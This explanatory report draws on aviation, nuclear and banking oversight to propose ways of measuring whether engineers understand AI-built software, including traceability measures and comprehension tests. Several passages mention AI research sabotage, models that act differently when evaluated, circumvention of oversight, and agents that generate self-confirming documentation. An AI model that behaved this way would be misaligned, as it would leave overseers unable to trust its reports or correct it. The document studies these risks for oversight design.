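DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. The US Federal Aviation Administration doesn't require companies to use it, but those that do must follow it in all applicable respects, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Engineers start with what the aircraft's systems must do, then write high-level requirements for the software, then low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Here is an invented requirement for each step, where "cabin altitude" means the air pressure in the cabin, expressed as a height.

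| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn the pilots within two seconds if the cabin altitude exceeds 10,000 feet |
| High-level requirement | Send the warning signal within one second, which leaves one second for the display |
| Low-level requirement | Read the sensor every 0.25 seconds and send the signal after three high readings in a row |
| Source code | `if high_readings >= 3: warning = True` |
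| Test | Supply one reading of 9,900 feet and three of 10,100, and check that the signal starts at the third high reading |

An engineer can follow these links down to check that every requirement has code and a test. In this example, the third high reading comes at most 0.75 seconds after the altitude passes 10,000 feet, so the code meets the one-second limit. An engineer can also follow the links up from the code to find out what it is for.

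The rule about three readings is what DO-178C calls a derived requirement, because the requirement above it doesn't cover ignoring a stray reading. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that engineers have to record why a derived requirement exists and pass the requirement to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Nobody did anything like this for the 0.8 in `dedup.py`.

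### Code that no requirement explains

Suppose the program also contains the line `if wheels_down: warning = False`. Engineers write their tests from the requirements, and none of these requirements mentions the wheels, so no test lowers them. When the engineers check which code the tests ran, they find that `warning = False` never ran. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement. The code may also be there for another model of aircraft, in which case it needs its own requirement and a safeguard that stops it from running on this one.

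If the code is a mistake, the developers should remove it, because it could silence a real warning during landing when no one has decided that it should. They may leave it in the source only if they show that the program the aircraft runs does not contain it and have procedures to keep it out of later versions.

This check can miss unexplained code that runs every time. The old `decode.py` replaced double spaces with single ones on every page, so any test of the file would have run that code. Someone would have had to read the line and ask which requirement it served to notice the problem.

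### Stricter duties for worse failures

How much a company must document depends on the worst harm a software failure could cause. The objective counts below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives | What the company must trace and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | As for B, plus the effect of each condition within a decision, and any machine code that doesn't correspond to the source |
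| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | As for C, plus both outcomes of every decision, with more checks by someone independent |
| C | Much smaller safety margins or a much higher workload | 62 | As for D, plus low-level requirements and source code, with tests that run every statement |
| D | Slightly smaller safety margins | 26 | Links from system requirements to high-level requirements and their tests |
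| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

At level D, a company can use a bought component without seeing its source code. So a complete set of records at that level is no evidence that anyone at the company knows how the software works internally.

In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to write out the argument behind DO-178C for NASA and found that the standard rarely explains why its objectives are sufficient. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, they note that aviation software has a good safety record, but that there is little evidence on whether such standards work.

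Carmakers use a similar standard, ISO 26262. It grades risks from A to D by how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could prevent the harm. IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, has three classes based on the injury a failure could cause. As amended in 2015, it requires manufacturers to link requirements, tests and risk controls for software in every class, but only the highest class needs a detailed design for each software unit.

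### Two simple measures

A company can summarise its records with two shares:

complete chains = requirements with a design, code and a test / all requirements

explained code = lines linked to a requirement / all lines.

Suppose the pipeline has 1,000 lines and the company has written down six requirements.

| Requirement | Design | Code | Lines | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only pages in permitted languages | Yes | `language.py` | 300 | Yes |
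| Drop pages from banned sites | Yes | `blocklist.py` | 60 | Yes |
| Mask email addresses and telephone numbers | Yes | `privacy.py` | 130 | No |
| Remove near-copies | Yes | `dedup.py` | 110 | Yes |
| Keep the better of two copies | No | The sort in `run.py` | 10 | No |
| Count the pages each step removes | Yes | `report.py` | 90 | Yes |

Four of the six requirements (67%) have complete traceability chains, and 700 of the 1,000 lines of code (70%) are linked. The other 300 lines are in `fetch.py`, `decode.py`, `length.py`, `quality.py` and the unlinked part of `run.py`. These gaps are part of what Storey calls intent debt.

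Both shares are easy to inflate. If the company linked all of `decode.py` to a new requirement to repair garbled characters, the code that changes the spacing would count as explained, even though the requirement doesn't cover spacing. One vague requirement, such as "prepare pages for training", could raise the second share to 100%. The first share also leaves out any requirement nobody thought to write down.

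### Whether traces help engineers

Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, tested whether trace links help people maintain software. They gave 71 participants real maintenance tasks on two projects that other people had written. Participants had links from requirements to code for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less.

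With the links, participants worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions (for example, six tasks in ten instead of four). An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability*, describes a very similar experiment with 52 people. The two experiments may share participants, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

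This is good evidence that accurate links help people find the right code and plan a change. It is weaker evidence about understanding, since participants had the links in front of them. A record that points Ben to `privacy.py` saves him a search, but he still has to figure out how the masking works. To measure what participants learned from the links, researchers would have to retest them without the links.

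A later study by Rempel and Mäder looked at 24 medium to large open-source projects. According to Mäder's summary in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), they measured how far the existing links could support development work on each component, then compared this with the component's number of defects. Components with more complete links tended to have fewer defects. The study was observational, so it doesn't show that better links prevent defects, as careful teams may both keep better records and make fewer mistakes.

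Real records are often worse than those in experiments. In 2014, Rempel, Mäder and colleagues compared the links in seven safety-critical systems with the relevant guidelines and found that none fully conformed. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) describes industrial links as frequently missing, incomplete or outdated, because engineers put off updating them when code changes. Neither finding gives a typical rate of such problems, which is hard to estimate because someone first has to establish every link that should exist. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes a search for links between a project's goals and its developers' discussions. The researchers couldn't tell what share of the links they had found because no complete list existed.

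### When the software is a trained network

Engineers can't trace each requirement to specific code in a trained network. Suppose a network has to spot other aircraft in camera images. Its program may be a few hundred lines that multiply and add numbers, and a single test image can run nearly all of them. What the network detects depends on millions of weights, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement. The company could link every requirement to the whole network and report 100% on both measures, but the links wouldn't help anyone find out why the network missed an aircraft.

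The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to replace that part of the traceability chain with a process it calls learning assurance. Engineers define the conditions in which the network will operate, set requirements for the data and check that the data meet them. They record how they trained the network and test it on data they kept separate. They then check that the version installed on the aircraft's computer still behaves as it should. In this process, the traceability links run from requirements to data and test results.

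Suppose the engineers list three distances, four kinds of light and three backgrounds, which makes 36 combinations. If they have enough images for 27 of them, they have covered 75%. This measure is useful because an inspector could ask about the other nine. But the records wouldn't show how the network uses the images, and the engineers may have left out a condition that matters, such as a dirty lens.

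Even if the network makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent images, its true error rate on similar images could be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The engineers would need far more images to show that errors are extremely rare.

EASA's rules for this are not yet final. It published its first proposal in November 2025, covering AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had neither responded to them nor published the second proposal. In June, EASA extended its concept paper, which sets out its thinking ahead of formal rules, to cover reinforcement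 learning and more advanced automation.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. They appear to have missed that date, since the annual report that EUROCAE (2026) released that month still lists ED-324 as under development. The working group has set a target of June 2027 for a EUROCAE document of supporting information.

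### Links written by AI

Language models can reconstruct missing links between requirements and code by comparing the two. Banerjee and colleagues tested several methods on three sets of software for which researchers already had lists of correct links. One method retrieves the files whose wording is most similar to the requirement, then has a model judge each one. In a second, a model reads all the code at once. In a third, two models generate arguments for and against links, and another model decides.

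Recall is the share of true links a method finds, and precision is the share of its proposed links that are true. The last two columns apply the average results to an imaginary system with 100 true links.

| Method | Recall | Precision | True links found | False links proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve similar files first | 42.3% | 43.6% | 42 | 55 |
| Read all the code | 80.9% | 17.8% | 81 | 374 |
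| Debate between models | 71.0% | 24.5% | 71 | 219 |

These results are much better than chance, since true links often make up only 1% to 5% of all possible pairs of requirements and files, but they are still too poor to use without checking. In one example, six files implement a feature that lets a tourist submit feedback about a site, but retrieval-based methods found only the two whose vocabulary resembled the requirement. *TraceLLM* (2026), which reports recall of about 60% to 70% for a different method, also concludes that people need to oversee the results.

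Researchers often combine precision P and recall R in a single score,

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R),

which gives more weight to recall. *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) justifies this by saying that missing a true link typically costs more than proposing a false one. That makes sense for an engineer who wants to find everything a change might affect and can discard wrong suggestions. It makes less sense for an inspector looking for code that nobody can justify. A false link gives such code an apparent reason to exist, so a tool that proposes hundreds of them could hide the very code the inspector needs to find.

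AI can also produce complete, consistent records that nobody has read. Suppose Ana asks an agent to write requirements, designs and tests for all the untraced code in the pipeline, then link everything. Both measures rise to 100%. But the agent based the requirements on the code, so the code is bound to meet them. For `dedup.py`, it might write "remove the later page when the ratio is 0.8 or more", which would make 0.8 look like somebody's decision. *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that all methods of recovering links work after the fact, and proposes building the links into the code instead. That would help keep them up to date, but an agent could write those links too.

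Aviation already has rules for programs that generate code. *A Verification-Driven Approach to Traceability and Documentation for Auto-Generated Mathematical Software* explains that most of these programs haven't been approved as development tools, so engineers must still fully test, review and certify the generated code. Applying the same rule to AI agents would at least require a person to review their work, though a tired reviewer could still approve 300 traceability links in an afternoon without opening the files.

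The company can test for this by planting false links among the real ones. If reviewers reject 12 of 20 planted links, they catch an estimated 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. Reviewers could catch many false links by matching words, so the examiner should also pick a few links they approved and ask how the code would have to change if the requirement did. For example, a reviewer who approved the link between `privacy.py` and its requirement should be able to say what the file would do with a telephone number in an unrecognised format.

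## How regulators in other industries examine people's understanding

A company's records can pass an inspection even if nobody on its staff has read them, so some regulators also test people. Aviation examiners check how well pilots fly by hand. In nuclear power, the American regulator examines reactor operators individually, while the British regulator assesses whether a company as a whole knows enough to judge its suppliers' work. US banking regulators expect a bank to have competent people question the models it uses.

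### Licensing the people who run a reactor

Everyone who works the controls of an American power reactor, except supervised trainees, needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A senior operator's licence also allows its holder to direct other operators. The table combines the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (Part 55) with details from the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024).

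| Test | What candidates do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Written examination | Answer 75 multiple-choice questions, plus 25 more for a senior licence | Before the first licence |
| Plant walk-through | Show or describe how they would carry out particular tasks | Before the first licence |
| Simulator test | Run a simulated plant in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions | Before the first licence |
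| Requalification | Take a written examination and an operating test | Written every two years, operating every year |

The plant's owner may draft these tests and grade the written one, but the NRC must approve them before candidates take them. NRC examiners run the walk-through and simulator test for new candidates.

The written examination draws on 14 topics, from the physics of fission to emergency procedures. Operators must know facts about the plant and the reasons for some of its characteristics, and senior operators must know the basis for its operating limits. A candidate could memorise these reasons, which is a good argument for also testing candidates in a simulator.

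No examination can cover everything an operator needs to know, so the regulations require questions on a representative sample of it. The plant's owner analyses operators' duties to identify the knowledge needed for them, and examiners also use documents such as the plant's safety analysis and reports of past incidents. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* includes an example of how to draw the sample randomly and systematically.

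An examiner could do something similar for the pipeline. Suppose engineers list 400 facts that people need to know to maintain it, including 120 about `language.py` and 20 about `blocklist.py`. For a test of 40 questions, the examiner would randomly draw 12 facts about `language.py` and two about `blocklist.py`. Giving each file a fixed share ensures that none is left out, and drawing at random stops the examiner from choosing favourite questions.

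The pass mark for the operator questions appears to be 80%. *CPNPP Comments on Draft Revision 12 of NUREG-1021*, from the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, quotes an earlier edition of the standards. Under that edition, operators seeking a senior licence who scored below 80% on the operator part could still pass overall but might need remedial training.

With 75 questions, few people will reach 80% by luck. Suppose each question has four options, and a candidate knows 60% of the material and guesses the rest. On average, she will get 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% right. Her chance of reaching 80% is about 4% on a 75-question test and 38% on a ten-question test.

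Simulator tests need equally clear standards. The NRC's standards give "start the pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch" as an example of a bad standard. An operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still meet it, so examiners have to agree beforehand how long an operator may wait. A repair exercise on the pipeline would need a similar limit, such as restoring `dedup.py` before the next training run starts.

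A candidate who fails can apply again after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one. Each time, the plant's owner has to describe the candidate's extra training. The NRC may excuse candidates from repeating a part they passed.

A licence lasts six years, covers only the plant for which the NRC issued it, and ends if the operator leaves the company. To stay active, operators have to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter. Those who don't must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can work alone again. The NRC renews a licence only if the operator has passed the requalification tests.

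### Leaked questions and coaching

An exam is a much poorer measure of understanding if candidates see the questions beforehand or copy the answers. The NRC's *Integrity of the Requalification Examinations* (1983) describes a senior plant official who certified that an operator had completed requalification, although the operator had handed in another person's answers. The NRC (2017) also cited a former operator at the Turkey Point plant in Florida for compromising his own written requalification examination in 2015. The company did not let him work his shift after the examination and removed his access to the plant. These cases show that some people cheat on such tests, but not how often.

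Letting nuclear plants write their own examinations makes the questions more likely to leak. The NRC's *Integrity of Operator Licensing Examinations* (1998) warned of this during a pilot programme in which plant staff drafted more of the material and had access to it for longer. The regulations now prohibit compromising an examination, even by accident. People who have seen the questions sign a security agreement, and the NRC restricts them from training or coaching candidates.

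A company could have the same problem if one agent both wrote the test on the pipeline and tutored Ben for it. The tutoring might concentrate on facts in the test, and Ben's score would then overstate how much he knew about the rest of the pipeline.

### Whether marks predict performance

The NRC (1999) uses examination results to license operators and check that they remain competent, and it regards the examinations as essential to safe operation. The NRC's view doesn't show that operators with higher marks run reactors better. The Inspector General audited how the NRC runs the examinations and found its oversight effective, but did not compare marks with later performance. The case for the examinations therefore depends mainly on their content, because the written questions come from an analysis of the job and the simulator resembles the job.

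Comparing marks with performance would be difficult. Serious accidents are rare, and operators work in crews, so it may be hard to attribute a good or bad outcome to one person. People also can't normally run a reactor until they pass, which leaves researchers with a narrower range of marks to study. If marks and performance have a correlation of r among all candidates, and the spread of marks among those who pass is a fraction u of the original spread, the correlation among those who pass is approximately

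r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.5, this gives about 0.28. A researcher could find a weak correlation among working operators even if the examination was moderately good at identifying people who would perform badly.

A company could avoid part of this problem by giving all its engineers the comprehension test and then, whatever their marks, a simulated incident. If engineers with higher marks repaired the planted fault faster, that would be direct evidence that the test predicts something useful. The company would need many more engineers than Ana, Ben and Chen to measure the relationship with any precision.

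### Knowing enough to judge a supplier's work

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites in Britain, expects a site's licensed operator to be an "intelligent customer" for work it buys from contractors. In ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), this means being able to recognise when work is needed, specify it, set standards, supervise it, and evaluate the result before accepting it.

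The licensee's staff don't need to be able to do all the work themselves, but they must be able to do more than repeat its conclusions. For example, when a contractor prepares a safety case (the documented argument that a plant is safe), the licensee's staff have to know enough to check the method and data, understand the limits of the analysis and challenge the contractor. They should also be able to lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator.

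Under ONR's guide, inspectors can choose particular contracts and ask the licensee how it wrote the specification, why it picked the contractor and how it decided that the result was good enough. They also check whether the licensee has identified the posts that require this knowledge and planned for the loss of people who are hard to replace. The guide doesn't set a written examination, a pass mark or a fixed interval between assessments. ONR expects the licensee to audit itself between inspections and its board to review whether it still has the necessary staff. The site licence requires adequate staff, so a licensee that lost this knowledge could be in breach.

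ONR says decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to several accidents and construction problems. Its examples include the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot, the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and problems at new nuclear plants in France and Finland. These cases support the need for competent customers, but they don't show how well ONR's inspections identify competent customers.

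A licensee can count its employees towards the knowledge it must keep, along with some secondees and contractors who work as part of its organisation. But it can't count the responsible designer, the outside company with detailed knowledge of the design. If a regulator applied this rule to the pipeline, the company couldn't count the agent's knowledge as its own, even if the agent passed a test on all ten files.

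### Keeping knowledge of the design

A nuclear plant may run for 40 years or more. The World Nuclear Association's *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization* (2017) points out that this is probably longer than the careers of its staff and of many people who worked on its design. The operating company therefore needs a way to keep knowledge of the design as people leave.

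The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report INSAG-19, *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003), defines what designers, operators and regulators should each do to keep a design sound. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets*, the IAEA requires the operating organisation to name a body responsible for the safety of the design. INSAG-19 calls this body the design authority.

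The World Nuclear Association proposes that the design authority obtain the information the design is based on, review the design's assumptions when new evidence appears, and control changes. Ana might have this role for the pipeline. If Ben wanted to delete the sort in `run.py`, she would have to find out why it was there before approving the change. An examiner would still need to test what she knew, as with the named owner of a file.

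Nuclear Engineering International notes that keeping full design knowledge is especially hard for companies that buy a turnkey plant, which a supplier delivers ready to operate. A company whose agent has built a pipeline is in a similar position. It may be worse off in one respect, because a plant's buyer can question its designers, while an agent may have no record of why it made a choice.

### Effective challenge at banks

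In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on models such as those that estimate whether borrowers will repay a loan. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

Both versions call for "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model and get its problems fixed. In the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence to bring about changes.

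A vendor's model is harder to review because the bank may not receive its code, data or method. The guidance still recommends that the bank learn about the model's design, development data and performance, check whether it suits the bank's purpose, and compare its outputs with what later happens. Bank staff or outsiders can validate the model. Comparing outputs with outcomes may reveal that a model works badly, but a model can perform well without anyone at the bank understanding why.

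The agencies set no exam or pass mark for reviewers. Validation usually happens before a bank first uses a model, and the bank decides how often to repeat it based on the model and the harm it could cause. The guidance is not enforceable. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy, describes the 2011 version as comparatively prescriptive and the new one as tailored to each bank's risks.

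The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. It presumably still covers a conventional credit model written by a coding agent, since its definition depends on how the model works rather than who wrote it. The agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### What makes examinations workable

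The nuclear examinations depend on the plant changing slowly. The NRC requires simulators to respond as the real plant would, and its examination standards include guidelines for freezing plant procedures while examiners prepare a test. An agent could change a pipeline much faster. If each month it made 10% of the still-correct facts on the examiner's list out of date, about 53% would still be correct after six months (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53) and about 8% after two years. A company would need to retest people after large changes rather than on a fixed schedule.

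Examiners also need an agreed syllabus. The NRC can list its exam topics in law because reactors have much in common. AI-built systems vary more, so a regulator might be able to specify the kinds of question, such as predicting the effect of a change, and let each company supply the facts about its own systems.

An outside examiner can't write good questions without access to the system and the people who know it. The NRC deals with this partly by letting plant owners draft the tests and then reviewing them. This uses the owners' knowledge but gives more people a chance to leak the questions. ONR's inspectors can ask staff to explain decisions about real contracts instead of using a fixed question paper, but the inspectors' judgements may be harder to compare between companies.

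Finally, failing a test must have consequences. The NRC can keep people who fail away from a reactor's controls. The company could stop Ben from approving changes to `privacy.py` until he passed a test on it. But Tavantzis and colleagues advise against judging individuals by their comprehension scores. A company that also wants to accurately measure its team's understanding may therefore need a separate test whose individual results don't affect anyone's job.

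## Comprehension measures as indicators for AI developers and regulators

A company that gave such a test every quarter could use the results as an indicator, a measure it tracks over time to inform or trigger a decision. If the score fell, the company might let its agents change fewer files until the engineers had caught up. Chan and colleagues and CSET have proposed indicators for companies that use AI to do AI research, but neither list includes a test of what staff understand. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on the most advanced AI models requires such a test.

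### The oversight gap

According to Chan and colleagues, people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for example by checking an agent's results for errors. The quantity they care about most is

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved.

They also define oversight capacity, which covers expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. A company may have this capacity but not use it, perhaps to save time. Suppose Ben understands `privacy.py` well enough to see that a change would leave phone numbers unmasked, but nobody asks him to review the change. The company then has an oversight gap even though it has no cognitive debt for that change.

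Automation could narrow the gap or widen it. Agents leave detailed logs, and if they run the experiments, researchers have more time to check the results. But agents also produce more for people to check, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, to be read together, for tracking oversight, the extent of automation and the pace of AI progress. They don't give a single unit for measuring the gap.

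| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; its performance compared with people and mixed teams; how often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in computing efficiency |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI output by level of review; incidents in which AI subverts research |
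| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; use of computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

None of these requires a researcher to predict, explain, repair or rebuild anything. The sabotage experiments come fairly close, but a company could improve its result by buying better monitoring software while its staff understood less. The number and seniority of researchers are also weak indicators of understanding, because an experienced researcher may know nothing about a system that an agent built last month.

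CSET's list came from a workshop in July 2025. Participants worried that people would become less able to understand and control AI research, and said researchers already found it hard to fully understand AI output. The list includes hiring patterns, the size of the tasks companies delegate to AI, and researchers' own impressions, which CSET marks as both valuable and easy to collect. Those impressions could show where AI still needs human help, but they are a poor substitute for a test because people tend to overrate what they understand.

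### Surveys, time and defects

Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how much faster AI makes each kind of task, how many hours it saves them and how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Anthropic has already asked its staff a question like the last one. Another survey would ask staff about major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. They would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change, and what human oversight it had. The answers could show that nobody checked the AI's analysis, but people might play down AI's part to protect their reputations.

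Software could also record how researchers spend their time by classifying their on-screen activity, for example as writing code, prompting an agent or reviewing its output. Review time is hard to interpret without knowing how much work is being reviewed. If engineers spend three times as long on review but have eight times as much code to review, they spend 3/8 as long on each line as before. The software also can't measure how hard someone is thinking, and staff may object to having their screens monitored.

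The metric closest to actual harm is the share of AI-written outputs that turn out to have defects. The company would take a random sample of code changes, analyses and training logs, and record what review each received, how serious any defects were and when someone found them. Here is an invented result for 200 code changes.

| Review | Changes | Defects found in review | Defects found after release |
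|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| Quick look | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Detailed | 40 | 8 | 2 |

The total defect rate rises from 4% without review to 25% with detailed review, because detailed reviewers find more defects and the company probably sends them its riskiest changes. The defect rate after release barely differs between the groups (4%, 5% and 5%), although review may have prevented a good deal of harm. To measure the effect of review, the company would have to choose at random which of several similar changes get a detailed review.

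Engineers' understanding can also fall while the defect rate stays low. If agents make fewer mistakes each year, engineers may get less practice at finding them, and the company might not notice the decline until an unusual fault takes weeks to repair.

### What the law requires

The nearest thing to a legal standard for comprehension is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. The current text requires providers to supply a system in a way that enables its overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", interpret its output and stop the system. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no test or pass mark.

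Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* now gives the date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product laws. The article protects understanding among people who oversee a finished system in use. It would cover a bank employee who monitors a credit-scoring system, but not Ana, whose pipeline prepares training data.

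The EU has meanwhile weakened a broader duty on AI literacy. The Act originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, which an examiner could have tested. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that such a strict duty would not suit every company and would burden small ones, so companies now have to take measures that support literacy instead. A company can show that it has done so by producing a training timetable, without testing what its staff understand.

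California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers must review the framework at least once a year. The framework must also describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight (DLA Piper, 2025). A developer could mention comprehension tests in its framework, but the law doesn't require it to run any.

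In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) consider how an auditor might check compliance with Article 14. The cheaper method is a checklist with items such as whether overseers have had adequate training. The auditor could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they catch its bad outputs. This costs more and takes expertise in running experiments, the results may not carry over to other settings, and the auditor might have to repeat the test when the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest testing overseers only where the checklist result is unclear. This would save money, but a course that taught nobody anything can still clearly pass the checklist, so auditors should also test a few of the clear cases.

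### An indicator built from tests

Suppose a large developer has 4,000 critical components, meaning parts where an unnoticed fault could do serious harm or spoil much of the other work. It could measure how well its staff understand them as follows:

1. The company lists the components and names the person responsible for each. A component with nobody responsible stays on the list and counts as a fail.
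2. An outside examiner draws 60 components at random.
3. The examiner studies each one, writes two sets of ten questions about it, and runs the system to establish the correct answers.
4. The person responsible answers one set without AI and then the other with the company's agent. A coin toss decides which set comes first.
5. The agent answers the set from the aided test alone, for comparison.

The examiner should include questions that require people to predict the effect of a change, explain why the design is the way it is, and find a fault. Rebuilding 60 components would take too much work, but the examiner could add a rebuilding drill on two or three. The examiner has to set the pass mark, say eight out of ten, before anyone sees the results. The examiner should also try the questions on people who know similar components and people who don't, to check that the first group usually passes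 and the second usually fails.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, described earlier, suggests that a developer can give an outsider the access needed to write such questions.

### What 60 tests can show

Suppose 42 of the 60 people pass without AI. The company estimates that staff understand 70% of its critical components, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%. Next quarter the examiner draws another 60 components, and 36 people (60%) pass. Even if nothing had changed, two samples of this size would differ by ten points or more about a quarter of the time. The fall is therefore weak evidence that understanding has declined, though a manager might well treat it as a warning. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 7.

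To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 70% to 60%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 353

tests each quarter. A slightly more exact formula gives 356, so 360 is a sensible target. With 60 tests, the chance of detecting the fall is only about 21%, and the company could count on noticing only a much larger one, from 70% to about 45%.

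If each component takes an hour of an engineer's time and four hours of the examiner's, 60 components take 300 hours and 360 take 1,800, which would occupy between three and four people full time. Retesting the same components each quarter with new questions would reduce the number needed. If a component's two results had a correlation of 0.5, about 180 components would be enough. But people would soon learn which components came up and study those. Comparing whole years is safer. With 240 tests a year, the chance of detecting the fall is about 63%, though the company would find out later.

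These figures hold only if the tests are independent. In a smaller company, 12 engineers might take five tests each, and someone who does well on one component will often do well on others. If results for the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the 60 tests would give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval around 70% would widen to about 53% to 83%.

The company can act on some of the results without waiting for a trend. The owners of 18 components failed, and the company can give them time to study or assign a second person to each component. A few of them will have been unlucky with the questions, but they would lose only a day to unnecessary study.

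### Whether testing the system is enough

Many engineers would rather spend the money on testing the software. Customers care whether it works, and a defect rate measures that more directly than an engineer's exam mark. These engineers can also argue that if agents become more reliable than the people who check them, reading the agents' code may come to seem as unnecessary as reading a compiler's output. Chan and colleagues make a similar comparison with higher-level programming languages. Nobody has shown that companies with higher comprehension scores have fewer serious incidents.

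This argument is convincing for a component like `length.py`, which a company can specify fully, test thoroughly and replace easily. It is much weaker where nobody has listed all the behaviour that matters. If an agent deleted the sort in `run.py`, every test of the pipeline would still pass unless somebody had known enough to test for it. Good test results may also overstate how well the most advanced trained models behave in use because, as Chan and colleagues note, these models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

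A company should therefore focus its comprehension tests on the components where behavioural tests are least trustworthy. It should also use the simulated incidents described earlier to check that the scores predict something useful. If several years of results showed that they didn't, the company would have little reason to keep paying for the indicator.

### Whether understanding with AI help is enough

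For routine maintenance, the aided score is more relevant than the unaided one. Engineers will nearly always have an agent available, so testing them without one may seem artificial. An agent can also search a large system and explain it faster than any colleague, so an engineer who remembers little may still be able to find out whatever the job requires.

Oversight is different, because part of the overseer's job is to notice when the AI is wrong. Suppose staff pass 57 of the 60 aided tests and the agent alone passes 54. The company can get correct answers about most of its components, but these results are weak evidence of whether its staff would notice an incorrect one. To test this, the examiner can mix 20 false explanations with true ones, much like the planted traceability links, and let staff use the agent to check them. If staff reject eight of the false ones, they catch an estimated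 40%, with an interval of about 22% to 61%. People who rejected nearly all the false explanations without rejecting the true ones would have much of the understanding they need for oversight, even if they did badly without AI. The examiner should reveal which explanations were false afterwards so that nobody keeps believing them.

### Gaming the score

A score can stop being a good measure once people have a reason to raise it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Suppose a company has 100 critical components and its staff understand 60. If it reclassifies 20 of the other 40 as non-critical, its score rises from 60% to 75% although nobody has learned anything. It could also choose a lenient examiner, have an agent coach staff on likely questions, or wait until shortly before the test to name whoever knows a component as the person responsible for it. The public would see only the higher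 figure, which could be worse than no figure if it led a regulator to relax oversight.

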